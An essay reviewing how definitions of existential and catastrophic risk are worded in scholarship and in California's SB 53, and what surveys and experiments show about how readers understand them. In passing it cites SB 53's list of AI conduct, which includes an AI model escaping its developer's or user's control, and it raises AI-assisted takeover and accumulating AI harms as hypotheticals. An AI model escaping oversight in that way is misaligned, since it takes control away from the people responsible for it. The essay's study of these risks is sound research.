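# How the wording of definitions of existential and catastrophic risk affects what readers take them to mean

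## What a definition of existential or catastrophic risk has to settle

In its narrowest use, "existential risk" means a risk of human extinction. Broader definitions add any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm on a global scale, from which recovery may be possible. Scholars and legislators set very different thresholds for such terms. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an "existential catastrophe" as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis, a research group, compares this definition with others. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on developers of the largest AI models, sets the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. (The text is in AGORA's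 *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws.) Human extinction today would cause more than 150 million times as many deaths as the 51 that would meet SB 53's threshold.

Neither usage is a mistake. Ord wants a term for the worst things that could happen to humanity, while the California legislature wanted a threshold at which companies have to assess dangers and publish what they find. Readers can misunderstand the term when they apply one text's definition to the other, or when they meet it undefined and supply their own.

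### A chance and an outcome

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds much unclear but treats it as reasonably clear that an existential catastrophe is a kind of possible event, and that an existential risk is a risk of that event, meaning a chance that it will happen.

Researchers still blur the distinction between a risk and the catastrophe itself. Convergence Analysis cites a model by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assume that a global pandemic arising from a certain kind of research has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this is a chance of creating a risk. Beard and colleagues thought the phrase could mean either that one such pandemic in ten thousand would end in extinction or that one in ten thousand would carry some risk of extinction. They rejected the second reading because any global pandemic surely carries at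 least a tiny risk of extinction.

SB 53 mostly distinguishes the chance of a catastrophe from the catastrophe itself, though its definitions include no noun for the latter. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks in advance, and developers must report harm from the "materialization" of such a risk within 15 days of discovering it. But large developers must also describe how they use third parties to "assess the potential for catastrophic risks", which, with the definition substituted in, means the potential for a foreseeable and material chance. A court would probably overlook the redundancy. A reader without training in law or in the study of these risks may simply take "catastrophic risk" to mean the disaster itself, in which case the law would seem to apply only after a disaster has happened.

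### How bad, and how likely

A severity threshold is how much harm an outcome must cause to fall under a definition. A probability threshold is how likely the outcome must be for the risk to count. A definition can set one without the other. An accident that would kill exactly 50 people does not meet a severity threshold of more than 50 deaths, even if it is almost certain to happen. Human extinction meets that threshold, so whether a one-in-a-billion chance of it counts depends on the probability threshold, if the definition sets one.

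A reader who multiplies probability by harm will sort cases differently from one who checks severity first and then probability. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance to 8,000.

Severity thresholds change while the label stays the same. The July committee analysis of SB 53 (California Assembly, 2025) gave the threshold as more than 100 deaths, but the enacted number is 50 and includes serious injuries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, first defined "catastrophic" financial losses as those above $10 billion, then raised the floor to $100 billion during piloting because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. The new floor is a hundred times the property damage threshold in the California definition. Raising it also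 left a gap in the scale, since a $50 billion loss is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

SB 53 sets no numerical probability threshold. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the reader has to decide what odds those words imply. A number would not necessarily solve this. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), which reviews earlier research on risk communication, reports that people with low numeracy often misinterpret numerical probabilities, and that readers differ widely over what the same verbal descriptions mean. Expert panels and the public also diverge.

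The same review describes a case from public health. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its Group 1 of carcinogens, a classification based on whether something can cause cancer. This caused widespread alarm, largely because the announcement did not make clear that the classification does not measure how much processed meat raises a person's chance of cancer. Readers could similarly mistake "catastrophic risk", a label for the size of a harm, for a statement about how likely the harm is, though this is an inference from a case that did not involve the term.

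### The other parts of a definition

A definition has to settle whose loss counts. Greaves argues that if *Homo sapiens* evolved into a different species, that would not in itself be a cause for concern, and so prefers "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" to "the human species" in a definition based on extinction. Ord keeps the word "humanity" but explains, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, that it is not meant to exclude the value of other animals, the environment or humanity's successors. Readers could not guess that from the definition alone. *Democratising Risk* argues more broadly that abstract and ambiguous definitions in this field often hide moral assumptions, which can distort which risks researchers put first. SB 53 avoids most of these problems by counting people and property.

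A definition also has to settle whether the harm must be permanent, which nobody can observe at the time. Greaves imagines a totalitarian takeover of the world with the help of AI. If an existential catastrophe has to be an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, an observer shortly after the takeover cannot be certain that one has occurred, since the regime might yet fall. Defining the catastrophe by *expected* loss removes that difficulty, but it makes the catastrophe itself, and not only the risk of it, depend on probabilities. The California definition does not require permanence, so serious injuries to fifty-one people are enough to meet it even if everyone recovers.

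A definition also has to deal with time. Greaves adds the word "premature" to extinction because humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe. A forecast needs a period, commonly a century, and a rule for dating slow disasters. Ord dates them by the point of no return, so a climate catastrophe could count as happening this century even if its worst effects arrived long afterwards. SB 53's phrase "single incident", by contrast, appears to exclude harm that builds up through many separate incidents, each too small to meet the law's threshold.

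A definition may also restrict the cause. Ord's covers any cause, while California's counts deaths only if they involve certain conduct by an AI model: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

A definition also has to settle how close the causal link between an event and the loss must be. Greaves gives the example of someone who helps a stranger cross the road and, through unforeseeable effects on who is later born, brings about a permanent dictatorship a century later. If a definition counts any event that "brings about" the loss, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this arguably a little strange, though not obviously harmful, since nobody could have acted on it. SB 53 specifies the link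 by requiring that the developer's activity "materially contribute" to the harm.

The definition also uses the words "foreseeable" and "material", which limit which risks count without giving a number. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the standard in New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, as narrower than California's. The bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. To many readers "probable" does suggest a higher likelihood than "foreseeable", but only a test on readers could show how much higher, and to how many of them.

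### What it means to measure an interpretation

A researcher who wants to know how people interpret "existential risk" could put any of these questions to them:

- Which scenarios belong under the term?
- How likely must an event be before the term applies?
- How likely is the event?
- What does a law that uses the term require people to do?

The answers can differ. On the first question, Ord would count a world that locks in its present state forever, if humanity's potential greatly exceeds that state, even though nobody in it would notice a disaster. Convergence Analysis supposes that laypeople think of a catastrophe as something faster, with a fairly clear start and finish and visible destruction. That guess is plausible, but checking it would require showing people scenarios and asking them to sort them. Asking for a forecast would not test it. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk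 Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares participants' probability estimates before and after an event at Harvard on AI and existential risk. It reports a mean rise of 6 percentage points among 89 people, 29 of whom moved up and 6 down. The estimates could have changed in this way even if everyone's idea of what counts as an existential risk stayed the same.

People's estimates of how likely a risk is do not show how much they want done about it. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but participants thought the chance would need to be around 30% for preventing extinction to become society's very highest priority. That 30% is a threshold for ranking the problem first, not a probability that a risk must reach to meet a definition. The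 same participants already considered extinction prevention a priority that deserved far more resources. Because the studies asked about "extinction", they do not show how participants would have responded to a wider term such as "existential risk".

Agreement about what to do can also hide disagreement about what a term means. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 78% of the 111 AI experts surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". The statement sets no severity threshold, so one expert could have agreed with a billion-dollar cyberattack in mind and another with human extinction in mind.

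A reader may be sure that a word applies to something and still doubt that a rule using the word covers it. The standard illustration is a ban on vehicles in a park, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) uses to introduce research on how people understand rules. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida gave lay participants cases in which the rule's text and purpose conflicted. For example, a working truck mounted on a pedestal as a monument is a vehicle but threatens no one's safety. Participants found a violation less often in such cases than in cases that violated both the text and the purpose, such as someone driving into the park at full speed. They were also fairly willing to find a violation when only the purpose applied, as with a person on foot swinging a chainsaw. By analogy, a survey that established exactly which events people call catastrophic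 might not predict what they think a catastrophic-risk law requires.

Judgments of probability also depend on when people make them. The same encyclopedia entry describes an experiment by Kneer and Skoczeń about a farm owner who decides against putting up flood barriers. Some participants read that the season stayed dry, others that a flood killed a worker and two children. Those who read about the deaths rated the flood as objectively more likely. When participants saw both endings side by side, the difference disappeared. A reader who asks after an accident whether the risk was "foreseeable" may be in the same position as participants who read only about the deaths, which is a reason to be wary of comparing answers given before and after a disaster.

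### Why the law cares, and what evidence there is

Ordinary meaning is what a word conveys to general readers of the language, apart from any special definition. American judges sometimes invoke it when the parties dispute a text, and Mouritsen, in *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation*, describes it as the sense the words carry without outside evidence of the author's intent. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (2023) reports that textualists justify this approach by arguing that a law should be read consistently with what its text communicates to the ordinary public. If they are right, how the public understands "catastrophic" bears on what a law means, at least where the law leaves the word undefined. A statutory definition, a clause fixing what a term means in that law, leaves less room for such arguments but still leaves some. SB 53, for example, defines "catastrophic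 risk" using the words "foreseeable" and "material", and its list of definitions covers neither. Judges have usually looked such words up in dictionaries, and some now search large collections of text. The two methods can give different answers. Many dictionary definitions make an airplane a vehicle, while the usual searches of text collections suggest it is not one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments by Tobia found that both methods diverge considerably from how survey participants use words, which is why there is interest in asking people directly.

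Few researchers have studied how people understand the terms "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk". The Legal Priorities Project, a legal research organisation, listed *The ordinary meaning of existential risk*, by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, among its 2022 papers. The organisation's research questions included how people ordinarily understand and use the term and how that might inform lawmakers. Most other evidence is indirect. Poll questions tend to be about likelihood or priority, and sometimes the poll's title is broader than its question. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), respondents named the factors they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, which leaves out existential catastrophes that people survive. Experiments on probability words come largely from other fields, such as medicine, and experiments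 on legal language use words like "vehicle". Summaries of enacted laws show how particular informed readers restated the wording. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's account of SB 53 changes "more than 50" people to "50 or more". But without a control group, such summaries can't show whether different statutory wording would have led those readers to write something else.

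## What the scholarly definitions include and exclude

Most scholarly definitions of existential risk derive from *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002). Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). Car theft is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one. He called a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, and defined existential risks as those whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An outcome can be terminal without killing anyone, as a lifetime prison sentence would be for a single person.

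*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) quotes Bostrom's 2013 definition, which covers the "premature extinction" of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" made explicit a judgment that Bostrom's 2002 paper already relied on. That paper's "shriek" category covers worlds in which humanity's successors achieve only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. Bostrom admitted that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable.

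A simpler definition covers only extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord word it as "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants", and they like how easy it is to understand. To show its weakness, they imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the earth for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under the extinction definition, the catastrophe is the eruption, although the regime had done most of the damage long before. They think Bostrom's definition is right to place the catastrophe at the takeover instead.

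Bostrom's wording is hard to apply if the regime's subjects have a slight chance of escape. Denying that the takeover is an existential catastrophe seems wrong, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as they have to prevent existential catastrophes. Calling it one seems odd if humanity does escape, because the loss was not permanent after all. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose defining an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction ...".

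Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that a long, flourishing future is worth 100 and every alternative is worth 0. If flourishing has an 80% chance, the future has an expected value of 80. If a regime then takes over and cuts that chance to 5%, expected value drops from 80 to 5. This loss of about 94% makes the takeover an existential catastrophe, even if humanity later escapes and flourishes. If escape becomes impossible, expected value drops from 5 to 0, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord count as another existential catastrophe. If humanity does escape, they call the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", after Tolkien's word for the happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

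In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) returned to potential with the short definition quoted earlier, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It does not mention extinction separately because an extinct species has no potential left. Ord did not say exactly how much potential must be lost, but in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he includes nearly complete destruction, where "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Convergence Analysis thought readers might still take "destruction" to mean complete destruction, and suggested inserting "the vast majority of". A commenter replied that keeping the definition short was worth more than adding those four words.

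### Five outcomes under four definitions

The table applies each wording to the same outcomes. It assumes that humanity had good prospects beforehand, that no other intelligent beings replace it, and that life under the dictatorship is grim.

| Outcome | Extinction only | Bostrom, both versions | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 90% die and civilisation recovers in 500 years | No | No | Depends on how likely recovery was | No |
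| 4,000 people survive and never recover | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Billions live under a permanent world dictatorship | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An accident kills 60 people | No | No | No | No |

Even the top row depends on the assumption about successors. If every human died but intelligent machines took over, "Earth-originating intelligent life" would survive. Greaves argues that such a takeover need not be an existential catastrophe if the machines then created large numbers of beings with good lives.

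The second outcome would kill more than seven billion people if it happened today, but Bostrom's definition excludes it because of the word "permanently". He also excludes a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from both, though they would be horrible. Ord likewise excludes "new dark ages". These outcomes are global catastrophes. According to *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, definitions of global catastrophic risk tend to require a large loss of life, such as 10% of humanity.

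The phrase "expected value" makes the second outcome harder to classify, because we know that civilisation recovers in the scenario but not how likely that was when the deaths occurred. In the numerical example, if a flourishing future remained 75% likely after the disaster, expected value would fall only from 80 to 75. If the chance fell to 5%, the disaster would be an existential catastrophe, and the recovery a eucatastrophe. Commenters on an online posting of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* disagreed over such a case, the prehistoric eruption of Toba. One said that only about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans survived it. Another doubted that the eruption had destroyed most expected value, given how things turned out. The reply was that extinction had been highly probable at the time, and a high probability of extinction is itself a loss of expected value.

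The words "end of existence" exclude the 4,000 survivors from the extinction definition. One could argue that a collapse "causes" the end if it leaves a population too small to last, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not read the word that broadly in the supervolcano case. Bostrom's term for the survivors' situation is a "crunch", in which human life continues but can never develop much further. Ord calls it an unrecoverable collapse.

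The dictatorship counts because "potential" and "expected value" do not depend only on how many people are alive. Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world "with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". A reader who equates catastrophe with mass death would miss this case.

The accident meets none of the scholarly definitions, although 60 deaths would exceed California's severity threshold. Almost no event in recorded history has been severe enough to satisfy the terms "drastically" and "large fraction". Bostrom calls even the world wars and the Black Death "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the standpoint of humanity as a whole.

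### What happens, and what was likely to happen

The word "expected" addresses the problem, described earlier, that people who witness a world takeover cannot be certain it will last. In one of Greaves's cases, the dictatorship has a 1% chance of eventually being overthrown. The takeover qualifies immediately if judged by expected value, but is only about 99% likely to qualify if judged by what actually happens. Greaves prefers the expected-value version but considers both reasonable.

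She also considers counting only the harm that is part of the event itself. This works fairly well for the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004, since the deaths are part of what people mean by "the tsunami", but it fails for existential catastrophes because most of the loss is spread over the entire future that would have followed.

Greaves argues that definitions based on "potential" still depend on probabilities. If humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, the dictatorship destroys none of it, because the 1% chance of overthrow keeps that future possible. Strictly, even extinction would destroy none, since an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could bring everyone back. Potential could instead mean how well things would be expected to go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. But many of the feared scenarios, including permanent dictatorship, are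 catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to follow that course. Greaves concludes that the sensible reading of "potential" is expected value.

If Greaves is right, Ord's verdict on the second outcome in the table should also depend on the odds of recovery. This is her reconstruction, not Ord's stated view, because he deliberately left open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. But it fits his remark that a catastrophe can leave "some remote chance of recovery" and still be existential.

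Greaves then states the expected-value definition formally. In one version, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α (E[V] − E[V | X])

V is the value of the future, E[V] is its expected value, and E[V | C] is its expected value given that C occurs. X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. The left side is the loss in expected value from C, and the right side is a large fraction of the loss from extinction. Comparing the loss from C with the loss from extinction avoids having to decide what counts as zero on the scale of value.

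With the numbers used earlier, the takeover lowers expected value by 75, and extinction would lower it by 80. The takeover therefore qualifies if α is 90%, since 90% of 80 is 72. An event that lowered expected value from 80 to 30 would be a loss of 50, which is enough if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. Greaves thinks either figure is reasonable. Ord's explanation also leaves this case unclear, because "the greater part" of the value has gone but more than "very little" remains.

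Greaves illustrates a flaw in the formula with a dictatorship that only its inner circle knows is permanent. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. If they learned the truth, their estimate of the future's value would fall sharply, so the formula would classify the discovery as an existential catastrophe, even though it changed only what people knew. Similarly, a scan that reveals a tumour lowers a patient's life expectancy without harming the patient.

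To solve this, Greaves replaces ordinary conditional probability with counterfactual imaging. This means working out what would follow if the discovery were made, while holding fixed whatever the discovery does not cause. Discovering that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the probability of permanence does not change, and only the takeover counts as the catastrophe.

The definitions also rely on different kinds of probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind, while Bostrom uses subjective ones to judge whether a risk exists, though not to define the catastrophe. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared would ignite the atmosphere. This later turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still calls the test an existential risk because, given what was known at the time, there was some subjective probability of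 disaster. Someone who reserves the word "risk" for objective chances would say the test was never a risk.

Greaves chooses evidential probabilities, meaning how likely something is given the evidence a particular person has at a particular time. This choice is awkward for past events. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone knew it, the evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover. Supposing that the takeover happened therefore changes no probabilities, and it no longer counts as an existential catastrophe. One answer is to judge a past event by the evidence from before it occurred.

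Objective chances would avoid this problem, but one must decide which chances to use. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1, and no event ever changes expected value. Greaves therefore considers the chances found in larger-scale descriptions of the world, such as the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy estimated at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But chemistry, psychology and political science all describe the world on a larger scale than physics, and it is unclear which field's chances to use.

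Her preferred definition also adds the word "permanent". She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all living in torment, after which life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could equal that from extinction. Since no realistic scenario works like this, she suggests that a definition could exclude it by requiring a "permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

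### Disasters with no single moment

Several of these definitions begin with "an event". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that discussion of AI has concentrated on sudden, decisive events, and quotes Ord as taking a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". She describes an alternative in which smaller disruptions accumulate and weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Her example is a world in 2040 where AI-driven manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and mass unemployment reinforce one another.

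Kasirzadeh accepts Ord's standard of extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential, but disputes how that outcome might come about. Ord's view also leaves some room for gradual causes, since he dates a slow disaster by its point of no return, but an accumulation of small harms may not have an identifiable one.

Suppose that twenty disruptions each remove a tenth of the remaining expected value. If it starts at 80, about 10 is left. Together the disruptions have removed nearly 88%, though no single one removed a large fraction. If a modest shock then destroys civilisation, only that shock meets the definition, which is the same mistake that Cotton-Barratt and Ord found in blaming the supervolcano. Treating the whole series as one long event would solve the problem. So would a version that Greaves considers but does not prefer, which tests whether a large fraction of expected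 value was lost between two dates.

### Whose values a definition contains

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp object to the moral assumptions in such definitions, a more basic disagreement than those so far, which are mostly about odd cases. Bostrom's account counts a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would accept this. They trace the view to transhumanism, total utilitarianism (on which the best outcome contains the greatest total of well-being) and a strong priority for the far future. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, similarly say that the field's earliest work rested on an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview.

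Later definitions do not specify what "value" and "potential" mean. Cremer and Kemp think this makes matters worse, because a moral assumption is easier to reject when it is stated openly. They also find Ord's plan circular. He wants humanity to make itself safe before reflecting at length on its potential, but people cannot tell whether they have protected their potential until they have some idea of what it is. In the case of the 4,000 survivors, for example, Ord's definition treats the permanent loss of agriculture and cities as a catastrophe, but someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality may ask why.

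They propose studying the causes of extinction and of global catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. Greaves gives the best reply, which is that researchers can keep an evaluative concept to explain why certain events matter and then study those events in more neutral terms. A descriptive definition also lets people agree on which events qualify while still disagreeing about how bad those events are. For example, some philosophers doubt that extinction would be very bad, either because people who never exist lose nothing or because humans do so much harm to other species.

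Cremer and Kemp ask how much value must be lost, how likely it must be that the loss is permanent, and how probable an event must be to count as an existential risk. Greaves replies that the vagueness of "a large fraction" is desirable because the concept is vague too. That is fair as an account of the concept, but it works better for philosophers than for people who have to apply the term consistently, because two risk assessors could follow the same definition and reach different answers.

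### One term for every audience

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction. They acknowledge that philosophers use the term more broadly, but argue that the debate about AI mostly concerns extinction, and that both critics and proponents use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" without distinguishing them. They cite a handful of prominent texts, which shows that the confusion exists but not how common it is. Their proposal would exclude the dictatorship and the 4,000 survivors. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on extinction, keeps the broader meaning, which includes irrecoverable collapse and "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios".

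Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already suggested the less drastic solution of using "extinction risk" for risks of extinction, which leaves "existential risk" available for the wider category.

The philosopher Emile Torres tentatively argues for using different definitions for different audiences. For the public, Torres favours defining existential risks as risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, because few general readers would work through a definition that relies on a technical idea like counterfactual imaging. Torres suggests that a definition based on a significant loss of expected value may be better for establishing the subject as a serious academic field.

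But the two definitions classify the fixed outcomes differently. If the deaths of 90% of humanity cause civilisation to collapse, the public definition includes the disaster even though civilisation recovers after 500 years. It excludes the world dictatorship because civilisation survives under it. Audiences also overlap. Cremer and Kemp report that the media repeatedly present Ord's 1 in 6 estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. In Torres's defence, Ord had given everyone the same definition, and the mistake still happened.

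None of these scholars tested their wording on readers. They can work out by argument what "permanent" or "expected value" implies, but not whether a lay reader notices those words or would put a dictatorship in the same category as extinction. Kasirzadeh lists four meanings in use for the word "risk" alone: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. Cotton-Barratt and Ord write that "extinction risk" will be "clear to everyone", which is plausible, but they cite no evidence.

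## Experiments on how people understand "existential risk"

Martínez and Winter's paper on the ordinary meaning of "existential risk" would be the most direct evidence, but the Legal Priorities Project listed it without saying who took part, which definitions they saw or how they answered, so we can't draw conclusions from the listing. In the other experiments, researchers asked people how bad extinction would be, which hazards worried them most, or how to divide resources between risks.

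In another paper, *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, Martínez and Winter (2023) report broad support among legal experts and laypeople, across genders, cultures and political views, for giving the distant future far stronger legal protection than it has today. This finding doesn't show how people understand "existential risk". Someone can support such protection without knowing what the term means, and two supporters may disagree about whether a permanent world dictatorship is an existential catastrophe.

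A researcher could test how a definition affects readers by randomly assigning them to groups, showing each group a different definition (and one group none), and asking everyone which scenarios from the same list count as existential catastrophes. The list would have to include hard cases, such as a collapse followed by a slow recovery, or a humanity that flourishes for a very long time but never leaves the solar system. If the readers who saw the word "permanently" left out the collapse and the others did not, the word would be the most likely explanation.

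### The York survey

In *Existential Risks: Who knows? Who cares?* (2022), Imogen Gaskell, an undergraduate researcher in psychology at the University of York, gave all participants the same definition, that existential risks "have the potential to permanently destroy human civilisation". The participants were 150 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Half were women and half men, their average age was under 30, and three-quarters lived in Europe. After reading the definition, they ranked eleven hazards from Ord's book by importance, tractability (how easily people can control the risk), neglectedness and worry.

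Climate change worried participants most, with an average rank of 3.14, followed by nuclear war at 3.57 and natural pandemics at 5.15. Unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, averaged 7.79, and only stellar explosions worried participants less. Ord had given unaligned AI the highest probability of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, at 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 1,000 for climate change. Across the eleven hazards, Gaskell found no significant correlation between participants' worry and Ord's probabilities.

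All participants read the same definition, so the results cannot show what effect it had. Gaskell describes the design as non-experimental and correlational. Participants might have given the same rankings after reading Bostrom's definition or no definition. The survey included an attention check, but this did not test whether participants understood or used the definition.

Respondents may well have ignored the definition. Someone who ranks climate change first could be thinking of floods and failed harvests rather than the permanent destruction of civilisation. The survey listed hazards, whereas Ord estimates the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe.

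The definitions did not match either. Gaskell attributes the definition that participants read to Bostrom, but Bostrom's own wording covers any permanent and drastic loss of potential, which could happen under a world dictatorship even if civilisation survived. The study's introduction uses a narrower definition, risks that could end humanity, which read literally would also exclude the scenario in which 4,000 people survive but never rebuild. Ord's probabilities are based on his own broad definition. Some of the disagreement over AI could therefore come from the wording, and some from basing the "expert" ranking on one person's estimates.

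Gaskell attributes the gap to low public awareness of the danger from AI. Awareness has grown since then, according to *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, so the 2022 ranking is out of date. The same article points out that people who place AI among their top three existential risks may have very different views of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. That problem affects any survey based on rankings.

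Participants also ranked climate change as the most neglected hazard, with an average rank of 4.67. The other ten averages lay between 5.75 and 6.41, close to the 6 that random ranking would produce. This is odd if "neglected" has its technical sense of receiving little attention compared with other problems. Participants may have taken it to mean that governments are not doing enough. If so, they read the word in its everyday sense rather than the technical one the researcher intended, and readers could easily do the same with "catastrophic".

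The survey also asked participants to guess how other people would rank the hazards by worry. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.807 with their own rankings, which Gaskell takes as a sign of egocentric bias. But accurate guesses would also produce a high correlation. A survey that asked how "most people" understand "existential risk" would have the same problem, because respondents might be reporting what they knew about other people or repeating their own view.

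### Extinction compared with near-extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, randomly assigned people to different wordings of a description of disasters, not of a definition. Their studies had about 2,500 lay participants in total. They tested a prediction by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit thought the greater difference was between 99% and 100%, but predicted that most people would think it was between peace and 99%.

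Schubert and colleagues first checked whether people think extinction is bad. Of 183 Americans, 78% said it was. When asked how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it, participants averaged 6.01 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also leaned towards saying that work to reduce extinction risk deserves funding more than areas such as education and health care do (5.43, where 4 is neutral). Participants didn't have to give anything up to say this in a survey, so the result probably overstates what they would accept in a real budget.

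For the main experiments, the researchers changed Parfit's example. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations of its own. They also lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and 100% dead last then said which difference in badness was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dead or that between 80% and 100% dead. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

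Each participant saw one of five versions:

- Deaths only: the three outcomes with no further explanation.
- Zebras: the same percentages, but of the world's zebras.
- Sterility: people lose the ability to have children instead of dying.
- Reminder: the deaths-only version plus a request to consider the long-term consequences. It explained that humanity could recover from losing many of its members and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died.
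- Utopia: if humanity survives, it lives for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way".

The table gives the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected. The last column covers people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | Committed to reducing existential risk |
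|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterility | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

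When the description mentioned only the deaths, fewer than a quarter of the British and American participants found extinction uniquely bad. The reminder roughly doubled that share in both countries, and with the utopia version, a clear majority in every group found extinction uniquely bad.

Schubert and colleagues registered their plans for the British and American experiments in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. Most of the British findings held up in the American sample. The exception was the sterility version, which had a large effect in Britain but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the American sample (P = 0.059).

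Two test statistics in the published account of the British experiment do not match the counts. The paper reports chi-squared values of 8.82 and 30.30 for the comparisons of the deaths-only version with the zebra and utopia versions, but recalculating them from the counts gives about 20 and 119. The printed values match other comparisons in the paper, so this looks like a copying error. The correct figures make the evidence stronger.

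A bigger worry is that the percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order, including 34 of the 99 Oxford students who saw the deaths-only version. Since the version people saw could affect how they ranked the outcomes, the groups in the table are no longer quite random. If the excluded people are counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British shares become 19% for deaths only, 39% for the reminder and 67% for utopia, so the main result still holds.

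### What the reminder changed

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on immediate death and suffering and neglect the long-term consequences. But the reminder supplied information as well as directing attention. The deaths-only version does not mention that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members. People who assumed that the survivors would die out or never rebuild had good reason to see little difference between the two catastrophes, and the reminder would have corrected that assumption. The experiment cannot separate these people from those who knew that recovery was possible but had not thought about it.

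The reminder also put "the long-term consequences" in bold. Some participants may have taken this as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted.

Besides promising an extraordinarily good future, the utopia version states that humanity does recover from the 80% catastrophe, while the reminder says only that it could. The utopia version also says that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. These other differences could account for some of the further rise from 50% to 77% in Britain, which Schubert and colleagues attribute to the promised future.

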